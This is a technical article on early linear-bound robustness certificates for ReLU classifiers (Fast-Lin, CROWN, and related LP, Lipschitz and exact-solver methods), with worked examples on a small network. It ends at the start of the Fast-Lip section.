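# Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN: the first linear-bound robustness certificates for ReLU networks

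## Minimum adversarial distortion and how it was bounded before 2018

A neural network classifier assigns a label to every possible input. How far an input can move before its label changes became a pressing question in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny changes to an image can produce large changes in a network's output. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. Many defences followed, and many of those failed against stronger attacks. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input below a stated size alters its label, however the change is designed.

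Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN are algorithms that compute robustness certificates. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip. Later that year, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues) generalised Fast-Lin into CROWN. To run faster, all three bound the minimum adversarial distortion instead of computing it exactly.

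### The quantity to bound

A feed-forward network passes an input vector x through m layers in sequence. Layer k multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W(k) and adds a bias vector b(k). In every layer but the last, each neuron then applies an activation function to its entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The notation m × [n] describes a network with m layers of weights, and therefore m − 1 hidden layers, with n neurons in each hidden layer. For example, a 2 × [20] network has one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs.

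An l-p norm measures the size of a change to an input x0, and the l-p ball of radius ε around x0 is the set of all x with ‖x − x0‖p ≤ ε. For p = ∞ the norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε. For p = 2 it is Euclidean distance, and for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, which an attacker may concentrate in a few pixels.

Let c be the class that the network predicts at x0, and let t be another class, the target. The margin is the difference between their scores, g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x), and the network does not predict t while g(x) is positive. The minimum adversarial distortion, r0, is the size of the smallest change to x0 that alters the predicted class, or equivalently the smallest distance at which the margin against some target reaches zero. Subtracting the target's last-layer weights and bias from those of the predicted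 class makes the margin the single output of a network, so bounding a margin is no harder than bounding an output.

Most methods also need pre-activation bounds. These are proven limits l and u on the number z that enters a neuron's ReLU, such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs 0. If l < 0 < u, it is undecided, and may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. Neurons that are always on or always off behave linearly, so only the undecided ones make the problem difficult.

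Linear functions, by contrast, are easy. Over the ball, a function a·x + b differs from its value at x0 by at most ε‖a‖q, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The proof is one line of Hölder's inequality:

|a·(x − x0)| ≤ ‖a‖q ‖x − x0‖p ≤ ε‖a‖q.

This limit is exact because some x in the ball attains it. The norm ‖·‖q is the dual of ‖·‖p. For the l-infinity ball, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, since the worst change moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction is worse. For the l-1 ball it is the largest absolute coefficient, and the l-2 norm is its own dual. The rule gives exact pre-activation bounds for the first hidden layer, where z is a linear function of x. From the second layer on, z depends on x through ReLUs, so it is generally not linear.

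### Network A and its exact radius

A network small enough to solve by hand makes the methods easy to compare. Network A has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and one output, which is a margin:

z1 = x1 + x2 + 1
z2 = x1 − x2
g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 1

Take x0 = (0, 0) and the l-infinity ball. At x0 the margin is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The coefficient vectors of z1 and z2 each have l-1 norm 2, so z1 lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, and z2 lies between −2ε and 2ε. The z2 neuron can be on or off at every radius, and the z1 neuron can be on or off once ε passes 0.5. For ε between 0.5 and 1 there are four on/off patterns, and g is linear within each.

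| z1 neuron | z2 neuron | g within the pattern | Smallest g in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 + 2·x2 | 2 − 2ε |
| on | off | 2 + x1 + x2 | 1 |
| off | on | 1 − x1 + x2 | 2 − 2ε |
| off | off | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, z1 is off, so x1 + x2 ≤ −1. This limits x1 and gives g ≥ 2 + 2·x2. The smallest value of g across all rows is 2 − 2ε, which is positive until ε = 1. At the point (1, −1) the margin is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so r0 = 1.

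### Exact values, certified bounds, estimates and attacks

Papers on robustness report several easily confused numbers for the same input. The exact r0 comes from a solver that accounts for the whole ball. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such a solver complete because, given enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. A certified lower bound, or certified radius, provably does not exceed r0. The methods that produce it are usually incomplete, so when they fail to certify ε = 0.1, that radius may still be safe. An uncertified estimate has no proof and may be above or below r0. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and the distance to any example it finds is an upper bound on r0.

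Weng and colleagues compared all of these on a 2 × [20] network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The l-infinity figures are averages over 100 test images with random target classes.

| Kind of number | Method | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | Linear programming | 0.0319 |
| Uncertified estimate | CLEVER | 0.0428 |
| Exact r0 | Reluplex | 0.0777 |
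| Upper bound | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.0806 |

The attack comes within 4% of the exact value on this network, but measuring that gap requires knowing the exact value. The certificate reaches about 40% of r0, and it is the only number in the table that is both quick to compute and able to support a safety claim.

### Bounds from Lipschitz constants

The oldest certificate uses only the weight matrices. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖p for all x and y. If g is the margin, it cannot reach zero within a distance of g(x0)/L from x0. To find an L for a whole network, Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer by the operator norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the general rules: Lipschitz constants multiply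 when functions compose, the ReLU has constant 1, and for the l-infinity norm a matrix's constant is its largest row sum of absolute values.

Network A's first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The output row (1, −1) also has norm 2. The product is 4, which gives a certified radius of 2/4 = 0.5, half the true value. The bound is loose because it combines worst cases that cannot happen together. For the margin to fall at rate 4, z1 would have to drop by 2ε while z2 rises by 2ε, but z1 drops that much only at the perturbation (−ε, −ε), and z2 rises that much only at (ε, −ε).

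Each further layer multiplies in another such mismatch, and *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the resulting constant can grow exponentially with depth. For l-infinity changes on MNIST, Weng and colleagues found that the norm product certified an average radius of 0.00263 on a 2 × [1024] network and 0.00007 on a 3 × [1024] network, while attacks needed distortions of 0.129 and 0.148. The gap was smaller in the l-2 norm, where the certified radii were 0.40 and 0.10 and attacks needed 1.88 and 2.04. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that a small constant guarantees that no adversarial examples exist nearby, but a large one does not imply that any do. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, which *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) gives as the reason researchers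 settle for upper bounds.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, narrowed the question. A classifier can have steep transitions between classes and still be nearly flat around x0, and only the slope near x0 matters. Their local Lipschitz constant, L_R, is the largest q-norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball of radius R. Moving from x0 to x0 + δ in a straight line changes the margin by the integral of the gradient times δ, and Hölder's inequality caps that integral at ‖δ‖p·L_R. The margin therefore stays positive while ‖δ‖p is below g(x0)/L_R. Since L_R describes only the ball of radius R, the guarantee stops there as well:

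certified radius = min( g(x0)/L_R, R ), for the R that makes this largest.

For a linear classifier the bound equals r0 exactly.

The theorem is useful only if one can bound L_R from above. Hein and Andriushchenko did this in the l-2 norm for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. Their network had 1,024 neurons and used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The slope of softplus increases with z, so bounds on z give bounds on each neuron's slope. They expanded the squared gradient norm into a sum over pairs of neurons, then used the upper slope bounds in positive terms and the lower ones in negative terms. Averaged over the test images, the guarantee from the global norm product was 0.13 to 0.69 times the local guarantee, depending on the dataset and the training method. The method was hard to extend to more layers because it would have to follow almost every path through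 the network separately. The theorem also requires a continuous gradient, which a ReLU network does not have.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), by several members of the Fast-Lin team, removed the second obstacle by extending the guarantee to ReLU networks, whose margins have kinks but are still Lipschitz continuous. It also estimated L_R instead of bounding it, and called the resulting score CLEVER. CLEVER draws batches of random points from the ball, computes the gradient at each point, and keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch. Extreme value theory restricts the distribution of such maxima to three families, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite right end-point. CLEVER uses the end-point of the fitted distribution as its estimate of L_R, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes, and divides g(x0) by that estimate to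 get the score. This would work perfectly on network A, where the gradient has l-1 norm 2 wherever at least one neuron is on. The score would be 2/2 = 1, provided the sampling ball has a radius of at least 1.

Sampling can also fail badly. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network, so that the input is rounded before the network receives it. The gradient is zero at almost every point, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. A true staircase is outside CLEVER's scope because it is not Lipschitz continuous, but Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. This makes the function Lipschitz continuous, and a random sample has almost no chance of landing on a ramp. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which do not saturate,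 and that many random samples probably escape a region of masked gradients. It treats rounding layers as a separate case. This may be a fair defence of CLEVER as a measuring tool for ordinary networks, but the score is still not a certificate, because no finite sample can rule out a steeper slope elsewhere in the ball.

### Exact solvers

The table for network A lists every on/off pattern, and with n undecided neurons there can be 2^n of them. Exact solvers try to avoid checking them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on the simplex method, an algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It gives each neuron two variables, z for the ReLU's input and y for its output. The weights, the ball and the condition g ≤ 0 are then all linear constraints, and only y = max(0, z) is not.

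Simplex begins with values that break some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets y and max(0, z) disagree temporarily. It first repairs variables that are out of range, then mismatched pairs, by adjusting either z or y. It splits the problem in two only after repairing the same pair five times, with the neuron on in one branch and off in the other. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the ball contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, the final values give an adversarial example. Repeating the query with different radii narrows the range that contains r0. For one test input, Katz and colleagues placed it between 0.025 and 0.05.

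Reluplex was tested on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough, because the resulting tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Some queries still timed out, and the problem is NP-complete, so any exact method can be expected to be slow in some cases. Weng and colleagues, working with MNIST images of 784 pixels, could run Reluplex only on networks with fewer than 100 neurons. The method is still being developed, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks.

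Mixed-integer programming hands the same choice to a general-purpose optimizer. For each undecided neuron Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the third constraint forces y to be 0, and when a = 1, the fourth forces y to equal z. The solver branches on the values of a and discards branches that cannot contain the minimum. Neurons known to be always on or always off need no such variable, so tight pre-activation bounds matter more than network size. Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds with a fast method, then refine them with linear programs only where tighter bounds could still show that a neuron is always on or always off.

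With these savings they verified networks of over 100,000 ReLUs, far larger than the very small networks to which Weng and colleagues had said exact methods were limited. The two accounts are compatible because the large networks had all been trained for robustness, which makes verification easier than it is for ordinary networks. The kind of robust training also matters a great deal. Of two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, the one trained against a certificate had 121 undecided neurons per image on average, while the one trained on adversarial examples had 546 and took almost forty times as long to verify.

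### The linear-programming relaxation

Mixed-integer programming leads directly to a cheaper method. Suppose a may take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on y then pull in opposite directions, since u·a grows with a and z − l·(1 − a) shrinks. They allow the largest y where they meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). What remains is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. The constraints describing the network are now all linear, so if p is 1 or infinity, a linear program finds the smallest margin. For p = 2 the ball adds a quadratic constraint, which usually makes the problem slower to solve. The relaxation allows all the activations the real network can produce, plus some it cannot, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on g. Wong and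 Kolter built their certificates on this relaxation and used them to train more robust networks.

Network A shows the price. At ε = 0.75 the bounds are −0.5 ≤ z1 ≤ 2.5 and −1.5 ≤ z2 ≤ 1.5, and the upper side of the second triangle is y2 ≤ (z2 + 1.5)/2. At the input (−0.25, −0.75) this gives z1 = 0 and z2 = 0.5. The program may set y1 = 0 and y2 = 1, for a margin of 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, although the real network has y2 = 0.5 and a margin of 0.5. No point does worse. Both y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≥ z1 hold, so y1 ≥ z1/2, and the relaxed margin is at least

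z1/2 − (z2 + 1.5)/2 + 1 = x2 + 0.75 ≥ 0.

The linear program therefore certifies every radius below 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 from the norm product but less than the true minimum distortion of 1.

The triangles also require l and u. For the first hidden layer, these come from the dual norm. In the tightest version of the method, every later neuron needs two linear programs, one for its lower bound and one for its upper, and each program includes all the triangles from earlier layers. A second hidden layer of 1,024 neurons therefore needs 2,048 linear programs for a single image at a single radius, and the search for the largest certified radius repeats them at each step. Weng and colleagues also tried a version that solves a linear program only at the output and takes the hidden layers' bounds from a faster method. Even so, they found linear programming infeasible beyond about 4,000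 neurons.

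## Fast-Lin: two parallel lines around each undecided ReLU

Fast-Lin avoids linear programs by replacing each triangle with a larger parallelogram, for which a formula gives the worst case. The resulting bound is looser.

### The relaxation of one neuron

Let z be the number that enters an undecided ReLU, with l < 0 < u, and let d = u/(u − l). For every z between l and u, Weng and colleagues use the pair of inequalities

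d·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ d·(z − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph cannot rise above it because the ReLU is convex. This line is also the top side of the triangle in the LP relaxation, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit to a 2017 paper by Ehlers. The lower line has the same slope, d, and passes through the origin. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d·z is at most z when z is positive and below 0 when z is negative, so the lower line never rises above the ReLU.

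The vertical distance between the two lines is always −d·l, or u|l|/(u − l). The parallelogram between them has area u|l|, twice that of the triangle. The extra area lies below the graph, so a relaxed neuron can output a negative number as low as d·l, while a real ReLU's output is never negative.

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, calls this the parallelogram relaxation and bounds the error of a whole network in terms of these vertical distances. Two other verifiers from 2018, DeepZ and Neurify, also use parallel upper and lower lines.

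### The sign rule

Take one output of a network with a single hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ w_r·ReLU(z_r) + b,

where r runs over the hidden neurons and each z_r is a linear function of x. A lower bound on f needs a lower bound on every term. If w_r is positive, the term is smallest when the ReLU is smallest, so the lower line takes the ReLU's place. If w_r is negative, the term is smallest when the ReLU is largest, so the upper line does. For an upper bound on f, the two choices swap. Neurons that are always on have d = 1 and need no relaxation, and neurons that are always off have d = 0. The result is two functions that enclose f throughout the ball:

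f_L(x) = Σ w_r·d_r·z_r + b − Σ w_r·d_r·l_r, with the last sum over undecided neurons with w_r < 0

f_U(x) = Σ w_r·d_r·z_r + b − Σ w_r·d_r·l_r, with the last sum over undecided neurons with w_r > 0

Both are linear in x, so the dual norm gives their extreme values over the ball.

Network A, with g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 1, shows the rule at work. At ε = 0.625 in the l-infinity norm, z1 = x1 + x2 + 1 lies in [−0.25, 2.25] and z2 = x1 − x2 lies in [−1.25, 1.25]. The slopes are d1 = 2.25/2.5 = 0.9 and d2 = 0.5. The first neuron has weight +1, so it gets its lower line, and the second has weight −1, so it gets its upper line:

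g ≥ 0.9·z1 − 0.5·(z2 + 1.25) + 1 = 0.4·x1 + 1.4·x2 + 1.275.

The coefficients sum to 1.8, so the smallest value of the linear lower bound in the ball is 1.275 − 0.625 × 1.8 = 0.15. Because this is positive, the radius 0.625 is certified. The true minimum is 0.75.

The bound reaches 0.15 at the corner (−0.625, −0.625). There z1 = −0.25 and z2 = 0, so both ReLUs output 0 and the true margin is 1. The relaxation sets the first neuron's output to −0.225 and the second's to 0.625, each as far from the true value as its parallelogram allows.

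The same calculation works for any radius. Once ε passes 0.5, d1 = 1/2 + 1/(4ε) and d2 = 1/2, and the lower bound on g is

1 + 1/(4ε) − 2ε.

It reaches zero at ε = (1 + √3)/4, or about 0.683. Fast-Lin therefore certifies every radius below 0.683. The LP relaxation certified every radius below 0.75, the product of norms gave 0.5, and the true minimum distortion is 1.

### From one hidden layer to many

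In a deeper network, the inputs to the last hidden layer's ReLUs are not linear in x, but they are linear in the outputs of the previous layer. Backward substitution therefore works one layer at a time. It replaces the last hidden layer's ReLUs with their lines and collects terms, which gives a weighted sum of the previous hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. This expression has the same form as the original with one layer fewer, so the step can be repeated until only the input is left.

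Weng and colleagues write the procedure with four kinds of matrix, all of which require known pre-activation bounds l and u for every hidden neuron.

- D(k) is diagonal, with one entry per neuron of layer k: u/(u − l) if the neuron is undecided, 1 if it is always on, 0 if it is always off. D(0) is the identity matrix.
- A(k) holds the weights that remain after substitution. It starts with A(m−1) = W(m)·D(m−1) and continues with A(k−1) = A(k)·W(k)·D(k−1), down to A(0).
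- T(k) records where the upper bound needs an upper line. Its entry for neuron r and output j is l_r if the neuron is undecided and A(k) has a positive entry in row j, column r. Otherwise it is 0.
- H(k) does the same for the lower bound, with l_r wherever the entry of A(k) is negative.

For output j, the enclosing functions are

f_U(x) = A(0)_j·x + b(m)_j + Σ A(k)_j·(b(k) − T(k)_j)

f_L(x) = A(0)_j·x + b(m)_j + Σ A(k)_j·(b(k) − H(k)_j),

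where k runs from 1 to m − 1, A(k)_j is row j of A(k), and T(k)_j and H(k)_j are column j of their matrices.

The proof is by induction over the layers. Suppose that f_j is at most a weighted sum of the outputs of layer k plus a constant. Replacing each undecided ReLU with its upper line where the weight is positive, and with its lower line where the weight is negative, cannot decrease the sum. The new weight on z_r is the old one times d_r. An upper line also adds −d_r·l_r times the old weight, which T(k) supplies. Since d_r is positive for an undecided neuron, the old and new weights have the same sign, so the definitions can use the sign of A(k) instead of that of the old weight. Expanding z_r in terms of layer k − 1 gives the weights A(k)·W(k) and adds the constant A(k)_j·b(k). The lower bound follows in the same way with the lines exchanged.

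Over the ball, the linear part changes by at most ε times the dual norm of its coefficients. The final bounds are

upper bound = A(0)_j·x0 + b(m)_j + Σ A(k)_j·(b(k) − T(k)_j) + ε‖A(0)_j‖q

lower bound = A(0)_j·x0 + b(m)_j + Σ A(k)_j·(b(k) − H(k)_j) − ε‖A(0)_j‖q.

Only this norm and the first layer's bounds refer directly to p, so an l-2 ball is no harder to handle than the others. Network A has the same r0 in all three norms, because the nearest point with zero margin is (0, −1), at distance 1 by every measure. Fast-Lin's certified radii differ:

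| Norm of the change | Exact r0 | Fast-Lin's certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| l-1 | 1 | 1 |
| l-2 | 1 | 0.878 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 0.683 |

For the same ε, the l-1 ball is the smallest of the three and the l-infinity ball is the largest. At ε = 1, the first neuron is never off in the l-1 ball, so only the second neuron needs a parallelogram.

### Why the lines are parallel

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the lower line did not have to be parallel to the upper one. Weng and colleagues chose it for speed. The sign rule decides which of two lines replaces a ReLU. When both lines have slope d, the weight on z is multiplied by d whatever the sign, and the decision affects only the constant. The upper and lower bounds therefore share every A matrix, and differ only in T and H. Subtracting one from the other gives

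f_U(x) − f_L(x) = Σ |A(k)_j,r|·|l_r|, summed over all undecided neurons r in all layers k,

which does not depend on x. For network A at ε = 0.625 the difference is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.85 at every input.

Parallel lines also let Fast-Lin use the same diagonal matrix D(k) to bound every neuron in a layer, with only ordinary matrix products. With unequal slopes, each neuron would need its own diagonal entries, because the neurons' weights on the previous layer have different signs, and its upper and lower bounds would need separate sets. A layer may contain a thousand neurons, so sharing one matrix saves computation. CROWN later gave up the shared matrix to get tighter lower lines.

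### Bounding the layers in order

The recursion needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and Fast-Lin computes them with the same recursion. For a given x0, norm, radius ε and target class, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Replace the last layer with the margin row, the predicted class's weights and bias minus the target's.
2. Bound the inputs to the first hidden layer with the dual norm. These bounds are exact.
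3. Sort the first layer's neurons into always on, always off and undecided, and form D(1). Treat the inputs to the second hidden layer as the outputs of a two-layer network, and apply the closed-form bounds to them.
4. Continue through the hidden layers, each time substituting all the way back to the input.
5. Apply the formula to the margin. If its lower bound is positive, the radius is certified for this target.

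Fast-Lin substitutes back from every layer but reuses much of the work. After bounding one layer, it keeps that layer's A matrices. To bound the next layer, it forms the product of the next weight matrix and the newest D, then multiplies each stored matrix by that product. Forming A(0) takes the most computation, and Weng and colleagues compare the amount to that of running the network forward.

### Why not use intervals

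Interval bound propagation takes less computation than Fast-Lin and needs no substitution. It computes the range of each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer, assuming that every neuron in that layer can take any value in its range independently of the others. In Tang's account this too is a parallelogram relaxation, with slope zero. The lines around an undecided ReLU are the horizontals 0 and u, and the distance between them, u, is always more than Fast-Lin's u|l|/(u − l). Around a neuron that is always on, the lines are u − l apart, while Fast-Lin has no error. Horizontal lines also discard the dependence on the input, so terms cannot cancel.

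A second hidden layer on top of network A's first one makes the cancellation visible. Let h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2), let the inputs to the second layer's two ReLUs be

y1 = h1 − h2 − 0.5
y2 = h2 − h1 + 1,

and let the output be s = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2). Take ε = 0.5 in the l-infinity norm. Then z1 lies in [0, 2], so the first neuron is always on and h1 = z1. The second neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies between z2/2 and (z2 + 1)/2. Backward substitution gives

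0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 ≤ y1 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.5,

and the coefficients sum to 2, so y1 lies in [−1, 1.5]. Since y1 + y2 = 0.5 at every input, y2 has the same range. Both neurons are undecided with d = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and both have weight +1 in s, so an upper bound takes both upper lines:

s ≤ 0.6·(y1 + 1) + 0.6·(y2 + 1) = 0.6·(y1 + y2) + 1.2 = 1.5.

The weights on h1 and h2 cancel, so A(1) and A(0) are both zero and the bound does not depend on x. The bound is also exact, because the input (0.5, 0.5) reaches it, with y1 = 1.5 and y2 = −1. Using only the ranges of y1 and y2 would have given the sum of their separate maxima, 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

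Tang's general algorithm has a setting for how many layers to substitute back through at each layer. Zero everywhere gives intervals, and going back to the input at every layer gives Fast-Lin or CROWN. Mixed schedules are possible too, and the example separates their effects:

| Bounds on y1 and y2 | Bound on s | Range of y1 | Range of y2 | Largest s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 2] | 3.5 |
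| Substitution | Intervals | [−1, 1.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 3 |
| Intervals | Substitution | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 2] | 1.92 |
| Substitution | Substitution | [−1, 1.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 1.5 |
| Exact | Exact | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] | 1.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the last substitution, from the output back to the input, and the rest comes from the better ranges for y1 and y2. Those ranges are still wider than the true ones. The result is exact only because the errors do not affect the worst input. The lower bound on s is 0.3, below the true minimum of 0.5.

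The gap between the methods widens quickly with more layers. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) compared simple layer-by-layer ranges with their own relaxation on a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and random weights. At ε = 0.05, the true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85. Their relaxation followed that range closely, while the simple method gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. Wong and Kolter warn against drawing strong conclusions from random networks, and their relaxation became much looser at larger radii.

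Interval bounds can be tighter than Fast-Lin's. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives only h2. The interval lower bound on its input is 0, so the neuron is always on. Fast-Lin's lower line for h2 is z2/2, which falls to −ε at the edge of the ball, so Fast-Lin treats the neuron as undecided. Tang's algorithm computes both kinds of bound and keeps the tighter one at each neuron, so substitution never makes a bound worse.

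### From bounds to a certified radius

Weng and colleagues first define the certified radius with separate bounds on the two scores, as the largest ε at which the lower bound of the predicted class exceeds the upper bound of the target. They note that bounding the margin directly, as in step 1 above, gives a better result. Suppose network A's margin comes from a predicted-class score of ReLU(z1) + 1 and a target score of ReLU(z2). For ε up to 0.5, the lowest possible first score is 2 − 2ε and the highest possible second score is 2ε. The difference, 2 − 4ε, reaches zero at ε = 0.5, while the margin row certified 0.683. Separate bounds are looser because they can use a different worst-case input for each score, whereas the margin row subtracts the coefficients before taking the norm, so both scores must use the same input.

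The lower bound depends on ε through l, u and every matrix derived from them, so a general network has no simple formula for the radius at which it reaches zero. Fast-Lin searches instead. It tries a radius, increases it if the check succeeds, decreases it if the check fails, and stops at a set accuracy or after a set number of steps. On network A, a search between 0.5 and 1 begins like this:

| Radius tried | Lower bound on g | Certified? |
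|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | −0.75 | no |
| 0.75 | −0.167 | no |
| 0.625 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.6875 | −0.011 | no |
| 0.65625 | 0.068 | yes |

The search runs once for each target class, and the smallest of the resulting radii holds against all of them.

When a check succeeds, the bounds l and u hold for every input in the ball and the lines enclose every ReLU, so the positive lower bound proves that the network's true margin is positive throughout the ball. The proof also covers every smaller radius, because the smaller balls lie inside the larger one. It does not depend on how the search reached that radius, so stopping the search early may give a smaller certified radius but does not invalidate it.

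A failed check proves nothing about the network, and it does not even show that larger radii will fail. Wong and Kolter describe their certificate, which rests on the same bounds, as monotone in ε. That is true if l and u stay fixed, but the algorithm recomputes them at each radius. Consider a network with one input x, x0 = 0, and margin

g = ReLU(x + 0.4) + 2·ReLU(−x − 0.5) + 0.15.

The margin never falls below 0.15, so every radius is safe. Both weights are positive, so Fast-Lin uses both lower lines. Its lower bound on g is 0.06 at ε = 0.5, −0.0375 at ε = 0.8 and 0.025 at ε = 1.2, so it certifies 0.5 and 1.2 but not 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the slope of the first neuron's line falls from 0.75 to 0.67 while the slope of the second's rises from 0.19 to 0.29. Because the two neurons respond to x in opposite directions, the coefficient of x in the bound falls from 0.375 to 0.083, which outweighs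 the effect of the larger ball. A binary search that tries 0.5 and then 0.8 will settle just below 0.6 and never try 1.2. The radius it returns is valid but less than half of the 1.2 that Fast-Lin can certify.

This happens because a narrower range for z does not always give a better lower line. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) defines one lower line as tighter than another if it is closer to the activation function everywhere between l and u. By that definition, no lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is tighter than any other, since two such lines cross at zero. The paper also reports that tighter lines can produce looser final bounds when different neurons use different sets of lines.

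### The cost of the parallelogram

Fast-Lin's bound on network A is 0.683, compared with the linear program's 0.75, because the parallelogram is too large a region. Backward substitution does find the minimum within that region, although Salman and colleagues describe it as a greedy way of solving the relaxed problem. Lyu and colleagues proved that if each activation function has exactly one line above it and one below, and every neuron's bounds use the same lines for the earlier layers, then the closed-form lower bound equals the optimum of the linear program with those lines as constraints. Fast-Lin meets both conditions, so a solver working on the parallelograms would also return 0.683, after far more computation.

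All of the loss therefore comes from the region below the graph. The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. A linear program can use either one or a mixture for each neuron in each problem, while Fast-Lin fixes a single lower line in advance. On network A at ε = 0.75, the linear program's minimum is 0 and Fast-Lin's bound is −0.167.

### The same bounds from the dual program

Wong and Kolter published the same layer-by-layer calculation of these bounds in November 2017, before Fast-Lin. They derived it differently, starting from the linear program over the triangles. Every such minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. One permitted solution is therefore enough for a certificate, and no solver is needed.

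They showed that the dual has the form of a network run backwards. It starts from the negative of the margin's weights at the output and multiplies by the transposed weight matrices on the way to the input. A neuron that is always on passes the value unchanged, and one that is always off sets it to zero. An undecided neuron multiplies a positive value by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side, and a negative value by a freely chosen number α from 0 to 1. In Fast-Lin's terms, α is the slope of the lower line.

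Wong and Kolter fixed each α at u/(u − l) rather than optimising it, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Their diagonal matrix is then identical to D(k). Like Fast-Lin, their algorithm for activation bounds starts with the first layer and uses each layer's bounds to compute the next. They found the largest certified radius with Newton's method instead of binary search. Newton's method chooses the next trial radius according to how fast the bound changes with ε, and it took five or six steps per example.

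Weng and colleagues write that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for the layer-wise bounds. They say they chose parallel lines for computational efficiency, while Wong and Kolter give "a quite different justification". But the first reason in Wong and Kolter's paper is also computational, since their choice of α makes the whole backward pass a linear function. With any other α, positive and negative values would have different multipliers, which is the complication that parallel lines remove from Fast-Lin.

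They give a different justification in an appendix, where they derive the dual again with conjugate functions, a standard tool of convex analysis. There they interpret u/(u − l) as the largest α that does not weaken the bound, because a larger value would add a penalty. This argument seems weaker than the computational one. A line through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1 stays below the ReLU, and the dual in their main theorem carries no such penalty for any α in that range. The best α depends on the network and the input, and may be larger or smaller than u/(u − l). CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line uses this freedom.

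Wong and Kolter's bounds came first. Lyu and colleagues credit them with first reducing the verification problem from a mixed-integer program to a linear one, and list Fast-Lin as concurrent work. The Fast-Lin paper cites Wong and Kolter's, and both appeared in the proceedings of the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Wong and Kolter wanted a bound that they could differentiate and minimise during training, so that the resulting networks would be easy to certify, whereas Weng and colleagues wanted to measure the robustness of existing networks, however they had been trained. Wong and Kolter ran experiments only in the l-infinity norm, though they mention that other norms require only a change to the dual norm. Weng and colleagues compared their bounds with linear programs in all three norms, and with the exact solver Reluplex in the l-infinity norm only. Their derivation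 needs no duality theory, only two inequalities for one neuron and a rule about signs. It also shows that the pair of lines is the only part of the method that depends on the ReLU, so a different activation function needs only a different pair.

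## Fast-Lip: bounding how fast the output can change

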